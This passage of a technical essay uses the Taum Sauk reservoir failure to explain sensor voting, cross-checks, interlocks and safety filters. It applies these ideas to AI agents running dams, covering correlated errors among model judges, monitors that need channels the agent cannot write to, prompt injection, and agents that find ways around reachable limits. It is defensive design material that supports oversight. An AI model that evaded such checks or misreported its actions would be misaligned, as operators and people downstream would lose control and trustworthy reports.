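Voting rules determine how redundant sensors are combined. Under a one-of-two rule, either sensor can trip the pumps. A two-of-two rule requires both, and a two-of-three rule requires any two of three. Each rule strikes a different balance between the risk of missing a real emergency and the risk of tripping the pumps when nothing is wrong.

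Suppose each sensor has a probability p of failing to respond when the water is too high. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the whole arrangement misses the emergency is

- one of two: p², because both must fail
- two of two: 2p − p², because one failure is enough
- two of three: 3p² − 2p³, because at least two must fail

The table uses p = 0.01. In one column, we assume that 10% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the sensors. In the last column, we assume that each sensor also has a 1% chance of giving a false signal during a pumping run, independently of the others.

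| Rule | Missed trip, independent failures | Missed trip, 10% of failures shared | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 |
| Two of two | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

On these figures, if failures are independent, changing from "either" to "both" makes false trips about 200 times rarer and missed trips about 200 times more likely. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the factor is 17 instead of 200. Two probes that must agree are less reliable in an emergency than one probe alone. The engineer's change at Taum Sauk added no hardware fault, but it meant that both probes had to work to trigger a trip, when previously either one was enough.

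The owner had reason to reduce false trips. RIZZO notes that an emergency stop puts heavy stress on the water passages and that repeated stops could shorten the life of the equipment. A third probe and a two-of-three rule would have made both false trips and missed trips rare. Voting would have done little against waves, which can wet every probe at once, but a delay of a few seconds would have helped because a wave soon passes.

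Adding more sensors eventually stops helping because some failures are shared. In the table, shared failures contribute 0.001 to the chance of a missed trip, whatever the voting rule. With five sensors, any three of which can trip the pumps, the chance falls to about 0.00001 if all failures are independent, but stays at 0.001 if 10% are shared. Lewin and colleagues suggest that a well-designed standby system should fail about once in 1,000 demands, and a high-integrity safety system once in 10,000. Three voting sensors could meet the first target if they failed independently, but would just miss it if 10% of failures were shared.

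Lewin and colleagues recommend using at least two level instruments and comparing their outputs, or three with voting where reliability has to be high. They also warn engineers to check where the instruments are placed, because moving water can distort a reading. Taum Sauk had enough sensors for the two-instrument arrangement and, until September, for the three-instrument one. But when the pipe came loose, all the sensors failed together, so three gave no more protection than one.

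### Average and median

The Taum Sauk controller averaged the readings from its pressure sensors. Averaging reduces small random errors, but one badly wrong reading can shift the average a lot. If three sensors should all read 20 m and one drops to zero, the average falls to 13.3 m, while the median, the middle reading, stays at 20 m.

The median is therefore usually the better choice for three sensors, though it is slightly less precise. With ordinary random noise, the median has about 67% of the error of a single sensor, compared with about 58% for the average. The median also needs at least three readings. With two, it is the same as the average, and if the sensors disagree, operators can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. Taum Sauk had this problem after staff removed the third sensor.

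In tests after the failure, one of the two remaining sensors read about 7.1 ft higher in cold water than in warm water at the same pressure, according to Hendron and colleagues. That error would raise an average of two sensors by nearly 3.6 ft and an average of three by 2.4 ft. A median of three would still be correct if the other two sensors were right. The owner said the sensor apparently had not behaved this way in service, and in any case a high reading would have stopped the pumps too early.

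Neither averaging the sensor readings nor taking their median can remove an error that all the sensors share. If a loose pipe lifts every sensor by 4 ft, both results are 4 ft too low, and the close agreement between sensors makes the wrong figure look trustworthy.

### The gauge in the power plant

Another instrument, a pressure gauge at the power plant, showed the error. It measured water pressure in the penstock, the pipe that connects the upper reservoir to the turbines. When the pumps and turbines are idle, that pressure gives the reservoir level. The gauge did not hang in the loose pipe, so the bend could not affect it.

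At 5:50 am on 13 December, the day before the failure, the reservoir sensors showed 1,591.68 ft and the penstock gauge 1,595.88 ft, a difference of 4.2 ft. The difference was still 4.2 ft after the plant lowered the reservoir by about 10 ft. If the gauge was right, the automatic limit of 1,594 ft meant a true level of about 1,598.2 ft, more than a foot above the lowest wall. Staff had almost a day to make that calculation, but nobody used the gauge as a check.

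It was an imperfect instrument. Its range was about 900 ft, against about 235 ft for the reservoir sensors. Manufacturers usually give accuracy as a percentage of range, so its errors in feet were probably larger. It was also unreliable while water was moving through the penstock. FERC found that its readings fell relative to those of the reservoir sensors as the water warmed in spring and summer, then recovered in autumn. An alarm with a fixed threshold might have sounded for much of the summer.

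But the two systems had agreed closely the previous winter, and the difference in December was in the opposite direction from the summer drift. A check can be less accurate than the main sensor and still detect an error of 4 ft. It would have been enough to compare the two readings whenever the plant was idle, allow for the season, and, if they differed by more than 2 ft, stop pumping until someone had looked at the wall.

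### Readings that cannot be right

The Taum Sauk controller could also have checked the level reading without an extra sensor. It had data on which pumps were running, so it could have calculated how fast the water should rise. Near the middle of the reservoir's range, two pumps raised the water a foot in six or seven minutes. On the last night, the reading rose only 1.15 ft in 20 minutes, when the water should have risen about 3 ft. The controller recorded these values but, as FERC points out, had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise.

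There was an earlier sign on 11 December, when the reading rose only 0.17 ft in 20 minutes with both pumps running and then jumped 1.4 ft in one minute. An alarm on either movement would have given the staff three days' warning.

Once this check raises an alarm, though, the alarm should stay on until someone confirms the water level by other means. By 5 am on 14 December, the reading was rising at the normal speed for one pump, but it was about 4 ft too low because the sensors had already moved. An alarm that cleared itself once the rate looked normal would have been off when the water went over the wall.

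Dam operators also use such checks to avoid opening gates by mistake. Barnbaum and Bell describe new automatic controls on the spillway gates of three Hydro Tasmania dams. If one level sensor shows an impossibly fast rise and its duplicate does not, the controller raises an alarm but ignores the reading. Such a reading can be easy to rule out from the water balance. The example reservoir, with a surface of 10 km², would rise 1 m in a minute only if the river brought in about 167,000 m³/s more than the gates released, which is over 80 times the inflow in the example's rising flood.

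Ignoring the reading is dangerous if the sensor showing no change is the broken one. For example, a dam upstream might fail while the duplicate sensor is frozen or mud is blocking its inlet. The working sensor would then report a real surge above the program's limit for plausible readings, while the duplicate showed no change. A limit based on past floods could exclude the most dangerous flood. A limit based on what is physically possible, including the failure of upstream dams, is safer but lets more false readings through.

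A sudden jump can also mean that a faulty sensor has started working again. If a sensor has been stuck 2 m too low and then comes free, its reading rises faster than any river could raise the water, but the new value is correct. The jump at Taum Sauk on 11 December was probably at least partly of this kind. The Tasmanian rule would not have rejected it, since both sensors hung in the same pipe, but a simpler rule against fast rises would have discarded the new reading and kept the less accurate old one.

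A controller should therefore ignore such a reading only briefly. It can check whether the quiet sensor still shows the small movements that real water makes, and compare both sensors with gauges upstream. If the high reading persists, someone has to treat it as possibly true. How long to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A pump that fills a reservoir can stop at once on the higher of two readings, but a spillway gate should not open so readily. In the large flood in the earlier table, with the gates holding, the example reservoir rises 9 cm in ten minutes and has 50 cm to spare, so there is time for a ten-minute check but not for an hour's wait.

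### When models check models

An AI agent that operates a pump or a gate might check its conclusions by asking copies of itself, or other models, and taking a vote. As with sensors, the vote helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Several studies since 2025 have found that their mistakes overlap a great deal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, many with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often in both sets. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

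Comparing models fairly takes some care, because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A standard measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by including the models' stated probabilities. Across 130 models, the researchers found that mistakes became more alike as capability increased. When nine models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model that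 checks an agent's work may therefore be too lenient if it resembles the agent.

Those studies used models that are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, a two-of-three vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one model alone. The models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

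A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many models are added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online products, applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

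| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The number measures how much statistical information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right. It still matters, because in Kohli's results all nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence would imply 99.99%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one and, like the median at Taum Sauk, could not correct a shared error.

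Kohli's figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. "Correct" meant the majority view of 100 people, and the sample was chosen to include many items that people disagree on, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Voting still helps in some cases, such as the *SynthAVE* panel, which beat each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Including weaker models also lowers a vote's accuracy, so correlated errors may not explain the whole gap.

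Extra copies of one model add the least. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed, and the second added 0.11 of an effective vote. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But for the strongest models, choosing another company may not be enough. Among those Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated nearly the same across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40).

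None of these tests involved pumps or gates, so the percentages don't carry over directly. The tests also leave out the possibility that every model in a plant may receive the same false reading. Suppose an agent at Taum Sauk had asked ten independent models whether it was safe to keep pumping at a reading of 1,593 ft. All ten could have reasoned correctly from that number and said yes. Like more sensors in the same pipe, their votes would add no evidence about the water level.

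### What makes a check different

According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), an added monitor helps only if it can distinguish two situations that the existing monitors, taken together, cannot. At Taum Sauk, each pressure sensor could give the same reading for water at 1,594 ft with a straight pipe as for water at 1,598 ft with a badly bent pipe. More sensors in the pipe could not separate the two cases, but the penstock gauge or a person looking at the wall could.

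Designers can apply the test to one fault at a time, such as a loose sensor, a stale data feed or a misread unit, by asking whether the check would give a different result if that fault occurred. Another language model with the same data fails the test for the loose sensor but might pass it for the misread unit. A short fixed program that calculates the expected rise from pump running time passes for the loose sensor, but an incorrect record of which pumps are on would make its result wrong too. No check differs in every respect, so the list of faults matters more than the number of checks.

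The same paper adds that checking a system that might hide something requires a channel the system cannot influence. If the system fully controls a channel, such as its own written explanation, studying that channel more closely cannot reveal what the system conceals. An agent's statement that it has closed a valve is therefore weak evidence. Even an honest agent may be repeating the command it sent rather than reporting the result. A position sensor or flow meter that the agent cannot write to provides better evidence.

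Different checks are often less accurate, so designers must again choose between missed and false trips. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small ones were right only about 66% of the time. Suppose one other model checks the choices of a leading model that is right 92% of the time. On the study's figures, a second leading model would disagree with about 40% of the first model's errors, and about half of its disagreements would be over real errors. A small model would disagree with about 55% of the errors, but only one in eight of its disagreements would be over a real error.

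The small model would therefore be a poor choice for an equal vote. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A weak check that makes different mistakes can be more useful as an alarm than as a vote, if someone can investigate the disagreements with little effort.

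For an agent that fills a reservoir, the check might be the pump-time calculation or a gauge like the one in the penstock. If either differs from the main reading by more than its known error, the pumps stop, even if the agent and every model it consults report high confidence that the level is safe. A spillway agent can't simply stop, so its checks have to warn a person while there is still enough freeboard for them to go and look at the water.

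## Interlocks that act independently of the agent

At Taum Sauk, the penstock gauge showed the error for almost a day, but its disagreement with the main sensors did not stop the pumps. A cross-check protects a dam only if a person or a machine acts on it in time, and an interlock does so automatically. If the main controller is an AI agent, the interlock also has to work when the agent goes wrong in a way nobody predicted.

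### Permissives, trips and lockouts

A permissive is an interlock that allows an action only if a condition holds. Ship locks use one on their gates. The controller fills the lock chamber and opens the gates only when the water inside has reached the level of the pool outside, according to *ETL 1110-2-553*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

A trip stops equipment that is already running. If a gate jams on its way down and the hoist keeps letting out cable, the cable goes slack, and the gate can later break free and drop. The trip stops the hoist motor as soon as a sensor detects the slack. USACE describes three kinds of detector at one lock with this problem: switches on a horizontal stretch of cable, photocells on a vertical stretch, and encoders that measure whether the counterweight pulleys are turning.

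A lockout holds equipment in one state until a person releases it. After a slack-cable trip, the hoist should stay stopped until someone inspects the cable and resets a switch by hand, even if the sensor reading has returned to normal. This matters more with an AI agent, because agents commonly retry failed commands, and a trip that clears itself may only delay them. Crews also lock gates during maintenance so that no remote command can move them. This protects the crew but takes away spillway capacity, as at the French dam that lost power in 2013.

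*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) applies permissives to AI commands at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The assistant would start with read-only access. Later it could propose commands from a short approved list, and an operator would have to confirm each one. A separate service would then check the equipment's state and block the command if, for example, it found a conflicting alarm.

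Blocking a command is usually safe for a particle detector, but a permissive on a spillway gate can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. Suppose a permissive lets a gate open only after a siren has sounded downstream. If the siren breaks during a flood, the gate stays shut. The designer could have the permissive expire after a few minutes or once the reservoir passes a certain level.

### What makes an interlock independent

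An interlock is independent if no single fault can both cause a dangerous command and disable the interlock, which requires more than adding a second sensor.

| What the interlock needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Its own sensor | One false reading misleads the agent and the interlock together |
| Its own logic | A crash or a bad software update stops both |
| Its own power | The power cut that disables the controller also disables its protection |
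| Its own path to the actuator | The interlock's signal has to pass through the controller it is meant to overrule |
| Priority over the controller | The agent's next command reverses what the interlock has just done |
| Settings the controller cannot write | The agent, or someone using its account, raises the limit |

The backup probes at Taum Sauk had their own sensors, but an engineer could change their voting rule in the program. Electrically separate equipment can also share a room. Lewin and colleagues report that standby generators often stand in the same chamber as the electrical switchgear, so one fire can disable the whole installation. Cables to several gates may run through one duct. Most spillway gates also lack lightning protection, and stray currents from a strike can weld moving parts together.

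*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar principles to AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. It treats an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Written instructions don't count as a safety limit, because the model may misread or misapply them. Limits on travel, speed and the rate of commands belong in the equipment's firmware or the control system wherever possible.

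The researchers also recommend a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It lets the agent read a named set of variables and write only to the few that its task requires. This restriction holds even if the agent's code changes or a script opens its own connection. The gateway does not settle conflicts between two legitimate users, so the researchers add a lock that every program must hold before it moves an instrument and that an operator can revoke.

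Stop buttons need the same scrutiny. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that cannot approve its own series of experiments, exceed the approved number of injections or alter the record of its actions. The stop control cancels only what the agent is doing and does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already begun. At a dam, a button like that would stop the agent while the gate went on opening, so the hoist needs its own stop control.

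### Reliability targets

Two international standards turn these ideas into requirements. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. IEC 61511 distinguishes the basic control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers must show that the two systems are sufficiently independent. If they count the basic control system as a layer of protection, they can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it.

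The standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level. For functions a plant needs at most once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Failures on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

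Lewin and colleagues give targets for gates of 1 in 1,000 for standby systems and 1 in 10,000 for high-integrity ones, which are the two ends of level 3. To qualify for that level, a system must also meet the standards' requirements for design, software and testing.

The probability covers the whole chain from sensor to gate. Suppose the sensors fail once in 5,000 demands, the logic once in 10,000, and the power supply and hoist once in 500. The chain then fails about once in 435 demands. Perfect sensors and logic would improve that only to 1 in 500, because the interlock would still depend on the same power supply and hoist. In the old installations that Lewin and colleagues assessed, the power supply and the mechanical drive each contributed about 15% of the potential for failure, more than the controls did. They warn that reducing an old gate's probability of failure to 1 in 10,000 may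 be difficult or uneconomical. They treat all such figures as orders of magnitude, because nobody has a method for adjusting them for wear.

How much protection an interlock adds also depends on whether it fails independently of the agent. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command in one flood out of 100, and the interlock misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one flood out of 100,000. But if 1% of the agent's dangerous commands come from a false water-level reading that the interlock shares, both fail in about one flood out of 9,000. The shared sensor causes about nine tenths of those joint failures, so making the rest of the interlock more reliable would hardly reduce the risk.

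### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the 1990s, lets designers use a capable controller without having to prove that it is always right. This untrusted controller normally runs the equipment, while a much simpler one that engineers can analyse fully stands by. A switching rule based on the state of the equipment transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep things safe.

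At the example reservoir, an AI agent could be the capable controller, perhaps saving water or smoothing the flow for people downstream. The simple controller could open the gates in steps until the water stopped rising. It might waste water, but would be needed only when the agent had let the reservoir get too close to its limit.

It is hard to decide how close the water can get to its limit before the simple controller must take over. In the large flood from the earlier table, 2,500 m³/s comes in and 1,000 m³/s goes out. If the gates need half an hour to open fully, the reservoir rises another 13.5 cm before the release matches the inflow, so switching with 10 cm left would be too late even if the simple controller worked perfectly. If one of the five gates were stuck, the other four could release only 2,000 m³/s, and even with them fully open the water would keep rising by 0.18 m per hour.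 The switching rule therefore has to depend on which gates are working at that moment.

The rule must also cover when the agent regains control. If that happened as soon as the water level dropped slightly, control of the gates could switch back and forth repeatedly between the two controllers. Requiring a larger drop and an operator's consent prevents this.

### A safety filter for the example reservoir

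A safety filter intervenes in smaller steps. This software checks each proposed action against a safety condition and alters or rejects any action that violates it. For the reservoir, the condition can come directly from the water balance.

Let h be the height left between the water and the highest safe level. The reservoir can be allowed to rise quickly when h is large, but it should rise more slowly as h shrinks. A simple way to require this is

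dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the condition always holds, h cannot shrink faster than an exponential decay, so it never reaches zero. With α = 1/(6 hours), a margin of 2 m would still be at least 0.74 m after six hours and 0.27 m after twelve.

The water balance links this condition to the gates. As the water rises, h falls by the same amount, so

dh/dt = (Q − I) / A

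where Q is the release, I the inflow and A the surface area. Putting this into the condition gives the smallest release that the filter accepts:

Q ≥ I − αA·h

With A = 10 million m² and α = 1/(6 hours), αA is about 463 m²/s. In the rising flood, with an inflow of 2,000 m³/s and 2 m to spare, the release must be at least 2,000 − 926, or about 1,074 m³/s. With 0.5 m to spare, it must be at least 1,769 m³/s. The filter leaves a proposed release above the minimum unchanged, but if the agent proposes 1,000 m³/s with 2 m to spare, the filter raises it to about 1,074 m³/s.

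The value of α determines how early the filter activates. The table gives the minimum release in m³/s for an inflow of 2,000 m³/s.

| Height left | α = 1/(2 hours) | α = 1/(6 hours) | α = 1/(24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | none | 1,074 | 1,769 |
| 1 m | 611 | 1,537 | 1,884 |
| 0.5 m | 1,306 | 1,769 | 1,942 |
| 0.1 m | 1,861 | 1,954 | 1,988 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With the two-hour setting, the agent can fill most of the remaining space before the filter acts, but the gates then have to open a long way in a short time. With the 24-hour setting, the filter forces a large release early and leaves much of the flood storage unused.

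The formula also works only if the gates can release as much water as it specifies. If the inflow climbs to 3,000 m³/s, the required release exceeds the gates' full capacity of 2,500 m³/s once h drops below 1.08 m. An agent that always released the minimum would reach that point in about 3.7 hours from a start at 2 m. With every gate open, the water would still rise 0.18 m an hour and reach the limit six hours later. Opening every gate at the start would have delayed this by only about an hour and a half. To do better, the filter would need a forecast so that it could lower the reservoir before the flood arrived.

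### When the filter's readings are wrong

The filter's calculation is exact, but it relies on measurements that can be wrong. If the level sensor reads 0.5 m too low, then when the true margin is 0.5 m, the filter calculates with a margin of 1 m and requires a release of 1,537 m³/s instead of 1,769. If the agent never releases more than the minimum, the reservoir keeps rising until the reading approaches the limit, and by then the water is nearly 0.5 m above it.

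An error in the inflow estimate has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a 1 cm error over five minutes put the estimate off by 330 m³/s. If the filter's estimate stays that much too low, the water levels off 0.71 m above the limit. Measuring over an hour instead reduces the overshoot to about 6 cm.

A frozen level sensor is worse. If it keeps showing 2 m of room and a separate instrument measures the inflow, the filter keeps requiring a release of 1,074 m³/s, and the water reaches the limit in six hours. Many dams, however, calculate inflow from the level. A frozen sensor shows no rise, so the calculated inflow always equals the release. The filter's condition is then met whatever the agent does, so the agent could close every gate and the reservoir would reach its limit in 2.8 hours without the filter intervening.

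Designers can allow for limited errors by assuming the worst case within those limits. If the level may be wrong by 0.1 m and the inflow by 330 m³/s, the minimum release with 2 m left rises from 1,074 to about 1,450 m³/s. Poor instruments therefore mean larger releases into the river below in every flood. No such allowance covers a frozen sensor, so the filter also needs a second instrument that works differently.

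Errors in the other direction can endanger people downstream. On the dry day in the earlier table, with 100 m³/s coming in and 2 m to spare, the filter requires no release. If a faulty gauge upstream then reads 2,500 m³/s, the minimum release rises to 1,574 m³/s, and the filter itself sends a flood towards the bathers. A filter that can force a gate open needs the same plausibility checks as the controller it supervises.

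### Trials with language-model agents

In the heater trial by Vyas and Mercangöz, the check was part of the agent's own loop. The agent proposed power settings, and other software agents tested whether each setting would bring the temperature closer to its target and stay between 0 and 0.3 W. If a proposal failed, the agent got an explanation and tried again. On the physical rig, GPT-3.5 needed 39 corrections for temperature and 20 for power.

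The corrections were useful because the language models in the trial sometimes gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter, or failed to account for heat escaping into the room. In one example, the model's temperature prediction was 0.1 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after thirty. Newer models should do much better on such calculations than these early ones.

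On the physical rig, the agent took 34 seconds on average to make each decision, and once took 73. The heaters stayed at their previous setting while it decided, so its readings went out of date and it needed more corrections. The delay would matter less at a large reservoir. The example reservoir rises only 3.4 mm in 34 seconds during the rising flood.

Vyas and Mercangöz's design hands control to a cautious fallback or a human operator if the agent uses up its attempts. In the heater trial, the system instead applied the best setting it had found by then, and in the planning tests it kept the last plan. Those procedures did not test the handover, which is the part of the design that most resembles an interlock.

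In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter, which they define as a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies safer ones, and a rule for switching between them. In their main test, a language model chose whether to steer a simulated car left, right or straight as it moved at constant speed among obstacles. The filter was a small language model that learned from the outcomes of many simulated drives.

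When this filter steered throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with exact knowledge of the car's position failed in 13.2%, so some starting positions probably made failure unavoidable. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4%. The trained filter's monitor overestimated its fallback's ability to rescue the car, a serious weakness for safety work, and flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover.

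The researchers also tried a monitor that blocked dangerous actions and did nothing else. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a good steering policy did not help much, because the monitor had learned to recognise only imminent collisions, and by then no steering could avoid the obstacle. A reservoir interlock that waits until the water is at the limit also acts too late.

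None of these failure rates comes near 1 in 1,000, not even that of the version that knew the car's exact position. A learned filter is also difficult to qualify for a high-integrity role, because engineers can only sample a neural network's behaviour, whereas they can check Q ≥ I − αA·h on paper.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, keep the language model away from the live decision. The model reads a machinery safety standard at the design stage and helps to turn it into a formula, which engineers then verify. For a robot working near people, the formula is

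distance ≥ top speed × response time + 1.5 × braking distance

Top speed here means the fastest that the person and the robot can approach each other. Two identical computers run fixed code in parallel to evaluate the formula while the robot runs. Each has its own power supply and watchdog timer, and each monitors the other.

Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the average response time was 35 to 40 milliseconds and the longest was 58. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 12 cm during the longest delay. The system detected a frozen processor in 2 milliseconds and a power drop in 38. It took two seconds to declare a sensor fault, because the designers chose a long wait to avoid false alarms. A computer that had to restart was unavailable for about 40 seconds, during which only its twin protected the worker.

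The duplicate computers guard against broken hardware, but they run the same vision software, so both may fail to recognise the same partly hidden worker. The researchers do not claim certification. Their tests measured delays and fault detection, but not how often the language model turned the standard into the right formula. That step is easier to supervise than a live decision, because the formula is one line of arithmetic and an engineer can spend a week checking it.

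### Operator approval at the Advanced Light Source

An AI agent already works at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system exposes over 230,000 variables. One wrong setting can interrupt the beam for at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours.

The agent runs on a software framework called Osprey, which requires it to write a complete plan before it uses any tool and lets operators edit or reject the plan (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*). Programs that only read and analyse data can run without side effects. Any program that writes to the accelerator's controls needs a person's approval, which is in effect a permissive whose condition is an operator's judgment.

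*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports a demonstration on the working machine. A user asked in ordinary English for a test of the magnets that make the electron beam emit X-rays. The agent looked up how far the gap in each magnet had opened and closed over the previous three days. It then wrote a program that moved each magnet through 30 positions and back, waited five seconds at each and measured the beam. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

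The user had sensibly asked the agent to stay within the previous three days' range, but that limit existed only in a program the agent had written. Osprey can enforce its own limits, including minimum and maximum values for each variable and lists of variables the agent may or may not change. These still work if a tired operator approves a bad program. However, the published evidence is a successful demonstration, with no count of the mistakes that the operators or the limits caught.

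The Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey for its accelerator. Most of that deployment is read-only, according to Du and colleagues, and the agent can write only to permitted channels, within a limit set for each one. The agent mostly starts existing, tested measurement routines instead of devising its own sequence of steps. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to adjust the same part of the machine, but restricted write access has so far kept this from becoming a practical problem. At a dam, two agents could each make an acceptable change to a different gate and together release too much water.

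### Limits that hold whoever sends the command

On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened the valves at a small dam on Lake Risevatnet in western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. heise online's *Cyberattack* reports that the dam's control panel was accessible over the web behind a weak password. The valves regulate the minimum flow that the dam must release, and opening them added 497 litres a second to that flow, about 7,000 m³ in total. The riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), so nobody was in danger. Norway's police security service later attributed the attack to Russian hackers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russian Hackers Secretly Open Dam Valves for Four Hours*.

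The intruders logged in and sent a command that an operator might have sent, so they did not need to defeat the valves' machinery. If an AI agent had been running the dam, limits in its instructions or planning software would not have stopped the command, because it would have bypassed them. The size of the valves, which nobody can change by logging in, prevented harm. Even fully open, the valves could release only half a cubic metre a second more than the minimum.

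A large spillway gate can release more water than a small one, but a local controller can limit how far it opens, and staff can change that limit only with a key at the dam. A flow meter with its own alarm would have revealed the Norwegian intrusion within minutes. Both protections work the same way against an intruder, a confused agent and an operator who types an extra zero.

An AI agent gives attackers another way in, called prompt injection. Someone who cannot guess the password may be able to plant instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists this among the risks. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published the guidance with seven other agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment,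 and the guidance names dams among its examples.

Under the guidance, owners should first establish whether an existing, simpler technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it continually, keep people overseeing it, build in failsafe mechanisms and plan for incidents. Staff should stay practised in manual operation and learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear themselves. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

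This rule is easier to follow at a factory, where the safety decision is usually to stop, than at a dam. In a flood, deciding how far to open the gates is both ordinary operation and a safety decision. A filter can divide the task by having fixed logic set the minimum release and letting the agent choose among the releases above it. That seems consistent with the guidance, provided the agent cannot change the logic, its settings or its sensors. This condition is needed because capable agents sometimes find ways around limits within their reach.

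### Hazards nobody wrote down

Critics object that a safety filter covers only the hazards someone thought to write down, and dam practice supports them. The tests of the new Rhine controller neglected the river below the dam. At the lock with the slack cables, according to USACE, nobody had considered that the pulleys could turn while the gate stood still. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work, since they train each filter for one fixed definition of safety.

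The objection is weaker when the rule concerns an outcome instead of a cause. The reservoir filter raises the release when the water gets too close to the limit, whether the reason is a software fault, a misread maintenance note or an intruder, so nobody has to list the causes in advance. Pandya and colleagues also define failure as an outcome, a collision or an overspent budget, rather than as a set of forbidden phrases in the agent's output.

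A list of permitted actions also helps, because the system then blocks anything its designers did not foresee. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* can run only registered samples within an approved budget, so it cannot start a new kind of experiment that its designers forgot to forbid. But in an emergency, such as a leak in the dam, staff might need to lower the reservoir much faster than the permitted actions allow, and they would need an override. Every override also lets someone defeat the interlock, by mistake or on purpose. Keeping the override locked up at the dam at least puts it out of reach of the agent and remote intruders.

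Interlocks don't protect against outcomes that nobody measures. An instrument can measure the height of the water behind a dam, but few dams have one that detects people on an island downstream. The filter derived above sets only a minimum release, so it would let an agent open every gate on a dry day.

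## Limits on how fast and how far an agent may act

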